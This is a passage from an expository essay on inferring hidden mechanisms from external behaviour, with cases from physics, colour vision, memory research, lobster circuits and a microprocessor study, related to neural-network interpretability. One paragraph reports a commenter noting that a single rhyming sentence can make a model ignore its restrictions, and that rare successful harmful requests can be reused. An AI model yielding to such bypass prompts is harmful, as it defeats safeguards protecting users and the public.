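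Gold's nucleus has a radius of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ cm, a fifth of that distance. Since *b* is inversely proportional to the particle's energy, particles with several times as much energy can reach the nucleus. Higher energy also helps because particles behave as waves, as physicists later discovered, and faster ones have shorter wavelengths, which can resolve finer detail.

Rutherford could infer the nucleus from counts of scattered alpha particles because he already knew the law for the force between charges and could calculate the counts that each arrangement of charge would produce. Knowing that a sealed box contains a ReLU network helps in the same way. Without such a law, an experimenter can still find a pattern in the outputs but may have a much harder time saying what causes it.

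### A formula for hydrogen's light

Hot hydrogen gives off light at only certain wavelengths. In 1885 Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four that Anders Ångström had measured most precisely:

$$\lambda = B\,\frac{m^2}{m^2-4},\qquad m=3,4,5,6$$

with *B* = 3,645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

| *m* | Balmer's formula (ångströms) | Ångström's measurement |
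|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,562.08 | 6,562.10 |
| 4 | 4,860.8 | 4,860.74 |
| 5 | 4,340 | 4,340.1 |
| 6 | 4,101.3 | 4,101.2 |

Balmer found his formula by writing the wavelengths of hydrogen's lines as simple fractions of a common number and looking for a pattern in the fractions. The formula also gave a fifth line, at 3,969.65 ångströms, which he had never heard of. A colleague then told him that other observers had measured that line and several more in the ultraviolet, and the formula closely matched those too. So it could predict lines he hadn't used to find it, although he had no idea why hydrogen should follow it.

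A reason came 28 years later. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, started from Rutherford's atom and assumed that hydrogen's one electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered τ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom emits light when the electron drops from orbit τ₁ to orbit τ₂, and the light's frequency is

$$\nu=\frac{2\pi^2 m_e e^4}{h^3}\left(\frac{1}{\tau_2^2}-\frac{1}{\tau_1^2}\right)$$

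where *m*ₑ and *e* are the electron's mass and charge and *h* is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Balmer's formula has the same form if we convert wavelengths to frequencies. With *c* for the speed of light, it becomes ν = (4*c*/*B*)(1/2² − 1/*m*²), so his lines are the drops to the second orbit. The factor 4*c*/*B* is 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and the uncertainty in those quantities could account for the difference.

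Balmer had tried to extend his formula by replacing the 4 with *n*² for other whole numbers *n*, while keeping *B* the same. For *n* = 3, this puts the first line at about 8,330 ångströms. In Bohr's theory, *B* also changes with *n*, which puts the line at about 18,750 ångströms, in the infrared series that Friedrich Paschen had observed in 1908. Balmer could not have known from his data that *B* depended on *n*. But physicists could find this out without a theory of the atom. Bohr notes that Walther Ritz, who worked with general formulas for spectra, had already suspected that the infrared series existed.

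Bohr's theory was more distinctive in what it implied about changes to the atom or its surroundings. Doubling the charge of the nucleus quadruples the frequencies, which gave him the spectrum of helium with one electron left. Some of its lines matched a series from the star ζ Puppis that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen. The theory also suggested why laboratory tubes showed only 12 of Balmer's lines when some stars showed 33. An orbit's diameter grows with the square of its number, and by the 33rd orbit the atom is so large that it fits only in an extremely thin gas. Balmer's formula has no term for nuclear charge or orbit size, so it cannot be used to work out either effect.

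Electrons do not move in the orbits Bohr described, and quantum mechanics replaced that picture in the 1920s. But Bohr was right that hydrogen has one electron bound to a nucleus and can have only certain energies, which was enough for the calculations about helium. He could therefore predict what would happen if a part changed without knowing how the parts moved.

### Drums that sound the same

Early spectroscopists thought atoms vibrated like musical instruments. *Hearing shapes of drums* (Giraud and Thas, 2011) quotes one of them, Arthur Schuster, who wrote in 1882 that finding the shape of a bell from its sounds would baffle the most skilful mathematicians. Kac (1966) turned this into a precise question: "Can one hear the shape of a drum?"

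A drumhead fixed at its rim can vibrate at a definite list of frequencies. They come from the equation

$$\Delta f + E f = 0$$

where *f* is the height of the drumhead at each point and is zero at the rim, Δ measures how sharply the surface curves, and each permitted value of *E* gives one frequency. Kac's question is whether two drums of different shapes can have the same complete list.

If we know that the drum is a rectangle, its two lowest frequencies are enough to determine its sides. For sides *a* and *b*, with *a* the longer, the two lowest values are π²(1/*a*² + 1/*b*²) and π²(4/*a*² + 1/*b*²). Their difference is 3π²/*a*², which gives *a*, and either value then gives *b*. For a drum of any shape, the full list of values determines the area and the perimeter. Kac suspected that it did not determine the shape, but *Hearing the shape of a drum* (Stewart, 1997) quotes him as unwilling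 to "bet large sums either way".

Gordon, Webb and Wolpert (1992), in *One cannot hear the shape of a drum*, proved him right with two different flat shapes that have exactly the same frequencies. In the best-known version, each drum consists of seven identical right-angled triangles, joined in different arrangements. We can cut any vibration of the first drum into its seven triangular pieces and build a vibration of the second drum from them. On each triangle of the second drum, we add together three chosen pieces, some with their sign reversed. With the right choices, the sums join smoothly and are zero along the rim, so they form a vibration of the second drum. Every piece obeys the equation with the same *E*, so the frequency is unchanged. The construction also works in reverse, so neither drum has a frequency that the other lacks.

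Such pairs seem to be unusual. Giraud and Thas count essentially 17 families found in 40 years, none of them convex, and describe classes of smooth, symmetrical shapes that the frequencies do determine. A listener can also learn more by hitting the drum in different places, because each frequency is loud at some points and silent at others. In *Hearing the shape of a drum by knocking around*, Wang, Wyman and Xi (2024) proved that a listener who hears the drum hit at every point, and knows where each hit landed, can determine the distances on the drum if no two vibrations share a frequency. This condition holds for nearly all shapes, but it fails for some pairs of highly symmetrical four-dimensional spaces that sound the same at every point, so hitting them in different places doesn't help to tell them apart.

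### A well that reflects nothing

Quantum physicists face a similar problem when they send waves at an unknown region and try to work out the forces inside from the reflected waves. In one dimension, a potential *V*(*x*) describes those forces by giving a particle's potential energy at each position *x*. The reflection coefficient gives the size and timing of the reflected wave for every incoming wavelength.

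In general, the reflection coefficient alone isn't enough to determine a potential. A potential may have wells that can trap a particle in bound states, each with its own energy. According to *On the determinant formula in the inverse scattering procedure* (2011), the standard method for recovering a potential needs the reflection coefficient together with each bound state's energy and norming constant, a number that describes how large the trapped particle's wave is far out on one side.

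Selg (2015), in *An improved algorithm for reconstructing reflectionless potentials*, studies an extreme case, in which the potential reflects nothing at any wavelength. With a single bound state, his formula reduces to

$$V(x)=-\frac{2C\kappa^2}{\cosh^2\!\big(\kappa(x-x_1)\big)}$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the particle's mass, κ sets the well's depth and width, and *x*₁ is its position. Judged by reflections alone, all these wells look like empty space. The wave that passes through does come out slightly shifted, by an amount that reveals κ. But the shift is the same wherever the well is, so no wave sent from far away can locate it. The norming constant supplies the missing position.

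The ambiguity disappears if the potential is exactly zero outside some finite region. *One-dimensional inverse scattering and spectral problems* proves that the reflection coefficient then determines everything, including the bound states. The theorem doesn't apply to Selg's wells because their tails never quite reach zero. If we cut the tails off far from the centre, the well must reflect a little, and in principle we could locate it from those faint reflections. Measuring them might require impossible precision, as with the deep attention layers whose effects shrink to 10⁻⁵⁴. Selg also considers it nearly impossible to obtain experimentally all the data that the general method requires.

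### Physics that leaves the mechanism out

In the examples so far, physicists used outside data to find something inside. But some of the most successful theories in physics include no account of the inside.

Thermodynamics is the standard example. It implies that an engine running between a boiler at 500 kelvins and surroundings at 300 can turn at most 40 per cent of the heat from the boiler into work, whatever the engine is made of. A better engine could drive a reversible engine backwards, and the two together would run forever on the heat of their surroundings. Nobody has ever built such a machine. The argument does not involve molecules, and engineers could rely on it before physicists agreed that molecules existed.

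In *What Is The Theory Of Relativity?* (1919), Einstein called thermodynamics a principle theory. In such theories, physicists start from general facts that experience supports and deduce conditions that every process must satisfy. Constructive theories explain complex phenomena in terms of simpler parts, as the kinetic theory of gases explains heat by the motion of molecules. Einstein placed relativity among the principle theories and thought their advantage was security. But he also wrote that when physicists say they understand a group of processes, they invariably mean that they have found a constructive theory.

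A principle usually leaves many mechanisms possible. Thermodynamics relates a gas's heat capacity to its other properties, but we have to measure the heat capacity first. Kinetic theory lets us calculate it from how the atoms can move, at least for a gas of single atoms. Giovanelli, in *Like Thermodynamics before Boltzmann*, argues that Einstein valued principles largely because they narrow the search for such models. Einstein compared physicists to people trying to understand a watch whose case they cannot open. They can try one hypothetical mechanism after another, or first look for a principle that rules most of them out. The principle would still not identify which of the remaining mechanisms is in the watch. Philosophers disagree about whether principle theories, such as thermodynamics, also explain things in their own right.

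Werner Heisenberg sometimes tried to remove hidden quantities altogether. *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024) describes how he developed his version of quantum mechanics in 1925 by restricting it to relations between observable quantities. He objected that the older theory calculated observable energies from the electron's position and orbital period, which nobody could observe. His approach worked extremely well, and he tried it again between 1943 and 1946 because existing theories of electrons and light kept giving infinite answers.

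Heisenberg's new programme centred on the S-matrix, which gives a number for each possible outcome of each possible collision. The square of that number's size is the probability of the outcome. The S-matrix is therefore an input-output mapping for particles, and Heisenberg wanted to work with it directly, without equations for what happens during the collision. He thought the route from such equations to observable results was too poorly defined, though he did not deny that the equations meant something.

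In the 1960s, Geoffrey Chew revived the idea for the strong nuclear force, which acts on protons, neutrons and many related particles. *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD* sets out his two principles. First, general requirements, such as that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one, should permit only one S-matrix, so physicists would not need a theory of smaller parts. Second, no particle is more elementary than the others, a principle Chew called nuclear democracy. In a 1963 lecture that Stern described in *Physics Today*, Chew proposed discarding every concept that is not directly observable, even space and time.

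Experimenters then found smaller parts inside the proton. Schwarz, who was Chew's student, recalls in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry* (2012) that experiments at the Stanford accelerator SLAC in the late 1960s made it clear that quarks are physical particles. The experimenters fired electrons at protons hard enough to break them up, and more electrons came off at large angles than a smoothly spread charge could account for, much as in Rutherford's case. In 1972 Murray Gell-Mann, who had proposed quarks, was still suggesting that theorists treat them as "fictitious". Within a few years physicists had quantum chromodynamics, a theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, which replaced Chew's programme as the account of the strong force.

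The S-matrix programme had other problems. *Explorations in the Space of S-Matrices* (2022) calls nuclear democracy an unattainable utopia, because self-consistency would have had to produce even the basic principles. Heisenberg himself came to think that the S-matrix gave useful results by "going around fundamental problems" that still needed solving (quoted in *From Heisenberg to Einstein?*, 2008). Still, the work led to string theory, as Schwarz describes.

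Chew's programme failed, but physicists did learn what is inside a proton from scattering data. Nobody has ever isolated a quark, and physicists believe in quarks because of experiments that observe collisions from outside. Chew was wrong to think that a theory could stop at the S-matrix.

### Things that physics describes only by what they do

One could argue more generally that behaviour is all anyone ever knows. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physics describes the structure of the world but leaves open what the things in it are like in themselves. Physics defines an electron's mass by how it responds to forces, and its charge by how it affects and responds to other charges. If physicists know even electrons only by what they do, understanding a mechanism may seem to be just knowing more behaviour.

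A mechanism can be described by the behaviour of its parts, but that is different from the behaviour of the whole. Bohr's explanation of the hydrogen spectrum refers only to what electrons and nuclei do, not to what the atom does. Balmer knew a great deal about the light that hydrogen emits, but he didn't know that the atom had a nucleus, so he could not have worked out the effect of doubling the nucleus's charge. Similarly, the two adders have the same overall behaviour but different mechanisms, even though each of their units is fully described by how it turns numbers into another number.

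So Russell's point leaves the distinction between behaviour and mechanism intact. It shows that explaining things by their parts eventually reaches parts that cannot be explained that way. Machamer, Darden and Craver accept this and say that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in whatever a field takes as basic. For a neural network, a natural place to stop is the multiplication and addition that each unit performs. We know exactly what those operations are, so Russell's doubts about the inner nature of electrons have no real counterpart there.

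### Learning mechanics

Some researchers now want to study neural networks the way physicists study gases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" that would describe how networks train, what their weights and activations end up like, and how well they perform. It would deal mostly with coarse overall statistics, and would aim to predict the average case accurately rather than give guarantees about the worst case.

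This may sound like behavioural study, but the data include the whole inside. Training changes the weights θ in steps,

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

where *L* is the loss, a measure of the network's errors, ∇*L* is its slope, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers know this equation in advance and can record every quantity in it. Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, so they are not in the position of Einstein's physicist with the sealed watch.

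Some of these laws still come from outputs alone. Scaling laws, for instance, describe how the loss falls as networks get bigger or train on more data. Like Balmer's formula, they can fit very well before anyone knows why. Other laws concern quantities that nobody could measure from outside, such as the sharpness of the loss curve. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½*s*θ², where *s* is the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies θ by 1 − η*s*, so the steps grow instead of shrinking if *s* is greater than 2/η. In many real networks, the sharpness rises during training until it is close to this limit and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

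Even a law about a network's internal structure may explain little about how the network performs a particular task. Swapping *a* and *c* turns the left-first adder into the right-first one, so the two have exactly the same sharpness if the training data are symmetric in *a* and *c*. Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to describe everything, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. They expect to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which they see as the biology of deep learning, with their own theory as its physics.

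*Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay from 2025, had already compared the two approaches. It observes that the biological approach, which breaks models into features and circuits, produces millions of features and an astronomical number of possible combinations. Thermodynamics describes vast numbers of molecules with a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, and the essay recommends looking for similarly general laws of language models. As early evidence, it cites findings that different networks follow similar paths during training and develop similar internal representations.

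One commenter objected that safety often depends on the details that such variables average away. If a single rhyming sentence can get a model to ignore its restrictions, an explanation that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that developers most need to prevent. Suppose a model refuses all but one of a million harmful requests. Fixing that failure would barely change its refusal rate of 99.9999 per cent, but anyone who finds the request that works can use it repeatedly. The commenter also thought a variable is only worth having if people can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort.

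The author replied that features and circuits are useful too, and that the hoped-for "second law of thermodynamics" was an example of a general guiding principle, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Such a principle would partly answer the objection, because it would apply to every case and not just the average one. Nobody has yet found one that rules out harmful answers from a language model. Physics also gives a reason to keep studying rare cases, since Crowther's measurements of typical deflections fitted the wrong model of the atom, and only the 1 particle in 20,000 revealed the nucleus.

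## What has neuroscience learned from the outside, and where did that fail?

Neuroscientists have no formula that predicts a brain's behaviour from its parts the way Rutherford's formula predicted scattering from an atom's charge. But people who study the senses can control a stimulus very precisely and know a lot about its physics. This helped them make two very good inferences about the inside of the eye from what people reported seeing.

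### Three kinds of receptor

Isaac Newton found that a prism spreads sunlight into a continuous band of colours. Yet artists and dyers knew they could match other colours by mixing three pigments. *The evolution of concepts of color vision* (Lee, 2008) describes how eighteenth-century scientists struggled to reconcile these facts. In 1775 the glassmaker George Palmer proposed three kinds of receptor in the eye, but he also assumed three kinds of light. Thomas Young dropped the second assumption in 1801. Light could vary continuously, and three colours would still be enough if the eye had only three kinds of receptor.

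Colour matching made this idea testable. A viewer looks at a test light beside a mixture of three primary lights and adjusts the primaries until the two look the same. Any three primaries will do, as long as no two of them can be mixed to match the third (Stockman and Rider, 2023, *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*).

Suppose we measure a light's energy at 81 wavelengths, from 380 to 780 nanometres in steps of 5, and write the results as a list **e**. A receptor's response depends on a weighted sum of those 81 numbers, so three kinds of receptor reduce the list to three numbers. If the columns of a matrix *C* hold the three sets of weights, two lights look the same when

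$$C^{\mathsf T}\mathbf e_1=C^{\mathsf T}\mathbf e_2$$

Many physically different lights satisfy this equation. Three adjustable primaries are just enough for the viewer to match any three target numbers, though sometimes the viewer has to add one primary to the test light instead. With two kinds of receptor, two primaries would be enough.

The physicist David Brewster thought that there were three primary colours because of the nature of light, not of the eye. James Clerk Maxwell answered him in the 1850s and 1860s with careful colour-matching experiments. He also found that two lights that matched could stop matching when seen through a coloured filter. The filter would have changed identical lights in the same way, so the two lights must have differed even when the eye could not tell them apart.

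Colour matching does not reveal how sensitive each receptor is to each wavelength. Different primaries give different matrices *C*, each a mixture of the true sensitivities, related to them by an invertible 3-by-3 matrix. Kalman found the same freedom in linear systems, and here too it allows for different mechanisms. Ewald Hering thought the retina compared red with green, blue with yellow, and black with white. Three such signals can be mixtures of Young's three, in which case they would produce exactly the same matches. The retina turned out to have receptors of Young's kind, followed by cells that compare their signals, though not quite in the pairs Hering proposed.

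Colour-blind people made it possible to work out the sensitivities of the cones, the receptors for daylight vision. Some colour-blind people lack one of the three types of cone and need only two primaries to match any light. Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, explain a simple way to use their matches. The matches of a person without long-wavelength cones depend on the middle and short cones, and those of a person without short-wavelength cones depend on the long and middle cones. Apart from its overall height, only one curve can be made both by mixing the first person's matching curves and by mixing the second person's. It is the sensitivity curve of the middle cone, which both people have. The other two pairings of these types of colour blindness give the curves of the other two cones. When Wandell and his colleagues tried this on matches collected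 between the 1930s and the 1950s, the results agreed with the modern standard to within about 25 per cent over most of the spectrum.

The method assumes that a colour-blind person's remaining cones are normal. It also relies on people who lack one type of cone because of a genetic accident, which is close to an intervention inside the system. Researchers inferred the number of receptor types from ordinary viewers, but to infer the receptors' sensitivities they compared viewers whose eyes differed in a known way.

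Much later, biologists measured how single cones absorb light and respond to it electrically, and the results confirmed Young's theory. Wandell and colleagues call the agreement one of the clearest connections between perception and nerve cells. They point out that engineers used the matching curves successfully before anyone had identified the cones, and that the curves would have worked just as well for colour photography if Hering had been right. Because researchers know the cones, the lens and the eye's other pigments separately, they can predict what happens when one changes, for example when the lens absorbs more light with age.

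### A single photon

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the dimmest flash that people could see after a long time in the dark. Their observers needed between 54 and 148 photons at the front of the eye to see the flash on 60 per cent of trials. The researchers estimated that 4 per cent of the light reflects off the eye, half of the rest is lost before reaching the retina, and at least 80 per cent of what remains passes through the rods, the retina's receptors for dim light, without effect. The rods therefore absorbed at most 5 to 14 photons, according to Reichardt's summary in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*.

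These photons fell on an area with about 500 rods. If five photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that some rod receives two of them is only about 2 per cent, and with 14 photons it is about 17 per cent. The observers saw the flashes much more often than that, so a rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

Hecht and his colleagues also estimated the number of photons in a way that did not depend on how much light the eye loses. Identical flashes do not always deliver the same number of photons to the rods. If a flash delivers *a* photons on average, and a person sees it whenever at least *n* arrive, the chance of seeing it is

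$$P=1-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{a^k e^{-a}}{k!}$$

Doubling the brightness of a flash that someone sees half the time would raise this to 75 per cent if one photon were enough, and to 97 per cent if it took six. The steepness of the curve therefore depends on *n*, the number of photons needed, while any loss of light in the eye only shifts the curve to higher brightness. The observers' curves fitted values of *n* from 5 to 8, which agreed well with the direct estimate.

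*The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (Pugh, 2018) recounts how later work changed part of this picture. Even in the dark, a molecule of rhodopsin, the rods' light-absorbing pigment, occasionally triggers the same response as a photon. This happens about 0.006 times a second in a primate's rod, or about three times a second in a patch of 500 rods. An observer must therefore decide how strong a signal has to be before saying yes, and the 1942 observers were cautious. With a more lenient standard, people can detect flashes a third as bright, but they also report more flashes that never happened. So the estimate of 5 to 8 photons partly reflected the observers' caution.

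The conclusion about rods still holds after this correction, because if people need fewer photons than Hecht thought, two of those photons are even less likely to reach the same rod. In the late 1970s, Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau directly recorded the electrical responses of single toad rods to single photons.

The 1942 argument depended on knowing that light comes in photons, roughly how much of it the eye loses, and how many rods the flash covered. With these facts, yes-or-no reports of seeing the flash were enough to establish that a rod can respond to a single photon, but they did not show how it does so. Biochemists later worked out the chain of molecular reactions that amplifies the effect of one photon into an electrical signal.

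### Searching memory

Psychologists who study thinking usually lack this kind of background knowledge and have often relied on reaction times instead. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) asked how people check whether something is in a short list they have just memorised. His participants saw one to six digits, one at a time, and then a test digit two seconds later. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, and made very few mistakes.

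Average reaction time started at about 397 milliseconds and rose in a nearly straight line, by 38 milliseconds for each digit in the list. A second experiment, in which each list stayed the same for many trials, also gave 38 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits a second. This is about four times as fast as they can say digits silently to themselves.

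Sternberg also concluded that people search the whole list even after finding the test digit. If they stopped at a match, they would need on average (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons for a list of *s* digits that contained the test digit, but all *s* for a list that did not. The line for "yes" answers would then rise half as steeply as the line for "no" answers, but the two lines were about equally steep.

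Sternberg did consider whether people might make all the comparisons at once. The more comparisons there are, the longer the slowest one usually takes, so reaction times would still rise with the length of the list. But if the comparisons do not affect each other, the rise gets smaller with each extra digit. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, with exponentially distributed times. Six in a row take 228 milliseconds on average, while six at once take

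$$38\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16\right)\approx 93$$

Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that independent simultaneous comparisons could produce, whatever the distribution of their times, and his data rose more steeply.

This left out comparisons that share a limited capacity. Suppose *k* comparisons are under way and each gets 1/*k* of the capacity, so that it finishes at a rate of 1/(38*k*) per millisecond. Comparisons then finish at a total rate of *k* × 1/(38*k*) = 1/38 per millisecond, whatever *k* is. The first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The others then share the freed capacity, so each later one finishes an average of 38 milliseconds after the one before. The total time has the same distribution as for six comparisons made one after another, so no amount of data on total reaction times for lists of different lengths could distinguish the two.

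James Townsend and other psychologists found such cases soon after Sternberg's experiment, and Townsend later proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) complains that many researchers still treated a rising straight line as proof of a serial search, when it mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line can be much better evidence for a parallel search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in exact proportion to the length of the list. Townsend also objects to calling a search serial by convention when the data fit both kinds of model, because people soon forget that the label is only a convention.

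A better experiment keeps the number of items at two and makes each comparison easy or hard separately. Suppose an easy comparison always takes 100 milliseconds and a hard one 150. The total times, leaving out the time needed to see the test item and move the hand, would be:

| How the search works | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison after the other | 200 | 250 | 300 |
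| Both at once, waiting for both to finish | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Both at once, responding when either finishes | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In a serial search, the two delays add up. In a parallel search that waits for both comparisons, the second delay adds nothing here, because the person is already waiting for the other comparison. With real, variable times, it adds less than it would alone. If the person responds as soon as either comparison finishes, the two delays together slow the response by more than the sum of their separate effects. Townsend describes proofs of such differences for large classes of models. The table also shows why *A New Approach for Assessment of Mental Architecture* concludes that researchers cannot settle the serial-parallel question without also asking when the search stops.

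These tests assume that making one comparison harder doesn't slow down the other. If two simultaneous comparisons share a fixed capacity, they take 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds, the same times as a serial search. So the better experiment replaces an assumption about capacity with one about what each change affects, and researchers have to support that new assumption with other evidence.

People may also differ in how they search their memory. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) reports that some participants searched the whole list, but only when they also had to recall it afterwards, as participants did in Sternberg's first experiment. Others seemed to stop when they found a match, or to compare all the items at once. After forty years of measuring reaction times, researchers had much better experiments but still disagreed about how people do one of the simplest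 things they do with their memory.

### Half a million circuits with the same rhythm

The two memory searches are simple mathematical models. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied the same problem with a more realistic model of a small group of nerve cells that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The cells fire in bursts, always in the same order: a pacemaker group, then a cell called LP, then cells called PY. They represented the pacemaker group, LP and the PY cells with one model neuron each. The model neurons had eight types of electrical conductance, in the tradition of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse.

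The researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Seven synapses, or connections, joined the neurons, and each could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated every combination, which came to

$$5^6\times 6^4=20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. About 4 million of these, or 20 per cent, fired their bursts in the right order. The researchers then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, all 15 features were within the range found in the animals.

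These circuits were very different. All 150 combinations of the three model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths. In one pair with very similar rhythms, every conductance the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. The researchers also picked three rhythms and looked for circuits that matched each one more closely, to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, in which most synapses still varied over the entire range.

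However, an observer who knew the circuit's general layout could deduce the approximate strength of one connection from the rhythm, though very little about the others. That connection, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, although the simulations had included strengths up to 100. It is also weak in real lobsters. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on which version of the pacemaker the circuit had.

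In all these circuits, a pacemaker inhibits two other cells, which then fire as they recover. Some differences in connection strength seem to be different settings of this mechanism, as with the rescaled adder. But the possible strengths included zero, so some successful circuits lacked connections that others had. Cutting one of these connections could ruin the rhythm in a circuit that has it, but would make no difference in a circuit that lacks it. Someone who wanted to predict the effect of an injury or a drug would have to know which circuit the animal had.

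Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring circuits to work in the presence of the chemicals that normally modify them might rule some out. More recently, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* starts from 100 models with different parameters and similar output, and tests how much each can change before its rhythm fails.

The simulations show that many different circuits could produce the rhythm, but they don't show that real lobsters contain those circuits. Earlier measurements had found that a conductance in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals. But in *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits have such different parameters. Evolution and development might favour a small part of the range that works. If so, knowing how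 lobsters grow would narrow the possible circuits, much as knowing what the workshop usually makes would help the owner of an adder narrow down its mechanism.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the idea that neuroscientists simply need more data from inside the brain. They used a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old games.

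Jonas and Kording treated three games running on a simulated chip, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulated activity, and they could remove any transistor. No neuroscientist has this much access to a brain. Jonas and Kording then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip and compared the results with what engineers know about it.

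| Method | What it found | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups mix local and large-scale wiring |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | The transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition |
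| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses | They had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Compare the timing of 64 transistors | Most pairs seemed almost independent, but the whole group did not | Very simple interactions gave statistics like those of brains |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
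| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | A map of influences between regions | Some influences were real, but the map missed others and included false ones |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | Some signals followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These are real parts of its operation but explain little about how it processes information |

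The removals are instructive because they are interventions, not just recordings. If removing a transistor stops *Donkey Kong* but neither of the other games, then *Donkey Kong* depends on that transistor, but the transistor may not be specific to *Donkey Kong*. It could belong to a circuit that adds numbers, and the game may have failed only because it needed a particular sum that the other games did not need while starting up. The same transistor could matter to a different set of games, or to a spreadsheet, and the experiment would not show this.

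The apparent sensitivity to brightness was misleading for a different reason. Jonas and Kording think it probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is darker at a stage when the program happens to use a certain transistor more, that transistor's activity will rise as brightness falls, even though neither directly controls the other. A neuron's activity can likewise correlate with something the neuron does not calculate.

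An engineering student would instead explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, works out what it means, and sends numbers to the right places. For example, the chip may add two numbers and store the result before going on to the next instruction. The student would mention registers, which hold numbers, and a unit for arithmetic, but could leave out individual transistors almost entirely, because the student knows how to build each larger part from smaller ones. None of the methods in the table produced these concepts, although the data contained everything the concepts refer to.

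This study is at least as much a warning about studying the inside of a system as about studying the outside. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings, a complete wiring diagram and free choice of which transistors to remove, but these methods still did not give them a satisfying account of the chip. People with full access to an artificial neural network are in a similar position.

The test was harsh in some respects. Nobody played the games after they started up, so much of the chip's behaviour never appeared. Jonas and Kording point out that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also think someone who already understood binary numbers could look for an adder and test whether a given group of transistors was one. The brain differs from a chip in many ways, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work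 better on it.

### Studying behaviour first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argued that careful study of behaviour should come before the search for its causes in the brain. They objected that many neuroscientists had begun to treat interventions on neurons as explanations. If an animal cannot perform a task without certain neurons, the experiment shows that those neurons matter but not what they contribute. They saw such interventions as tests of causation and looked to behavioural work for understanding.

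One of their examples was the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. In an earlier experiment, patients and healthy people had to keep reaching for a target until they had made 20 movements within a required range of speeds. The patients were just as accurate, but they needed more attempts, especially when the movements took more energy. This suggested that they were slow because their brains gave too much weight to effort, rather than because they could not move quickly without losing accuracy. A researcher who knows this will look for something quite different in the brain from one who assumes that the patients are unable to move fast.

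The chip supports this argument. Someone who ran small test programs on it and looked only at the results could discover that it can add, compare and store numbers. They would then know to look for the parts that do these things, and could remove transistors while the chip was doing only one of them. But the programs would not show whether the chip adds binary digits all at once or one at a time. Krakauer and his co-authors make a strong case for studying behaviour first. It doesn't follow that behaviour alone gives an understanding of the mechanism, and Sternberg's experiment is a good reason to doubt it.

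(György Buzsáki's *The Brain from Inside Out*, from 2019, calls research "outside-in" if it starts from psychologists' concepts and looks for matching brain activity, and "inside-out" if it starts from the brain's own activity, which is a different distinction from reasoning from behaviour to parts or from parts to behaviour.)

### Prediction without a mechanism

Researchers can now train artificial neural networks to predict brain activity and human behaviour far more accurately than traditional theories can. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded many neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. Their network learned to predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. It also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training data, such as moving dots and patterns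 of noise, and the network worked for new mice after a little extra training.

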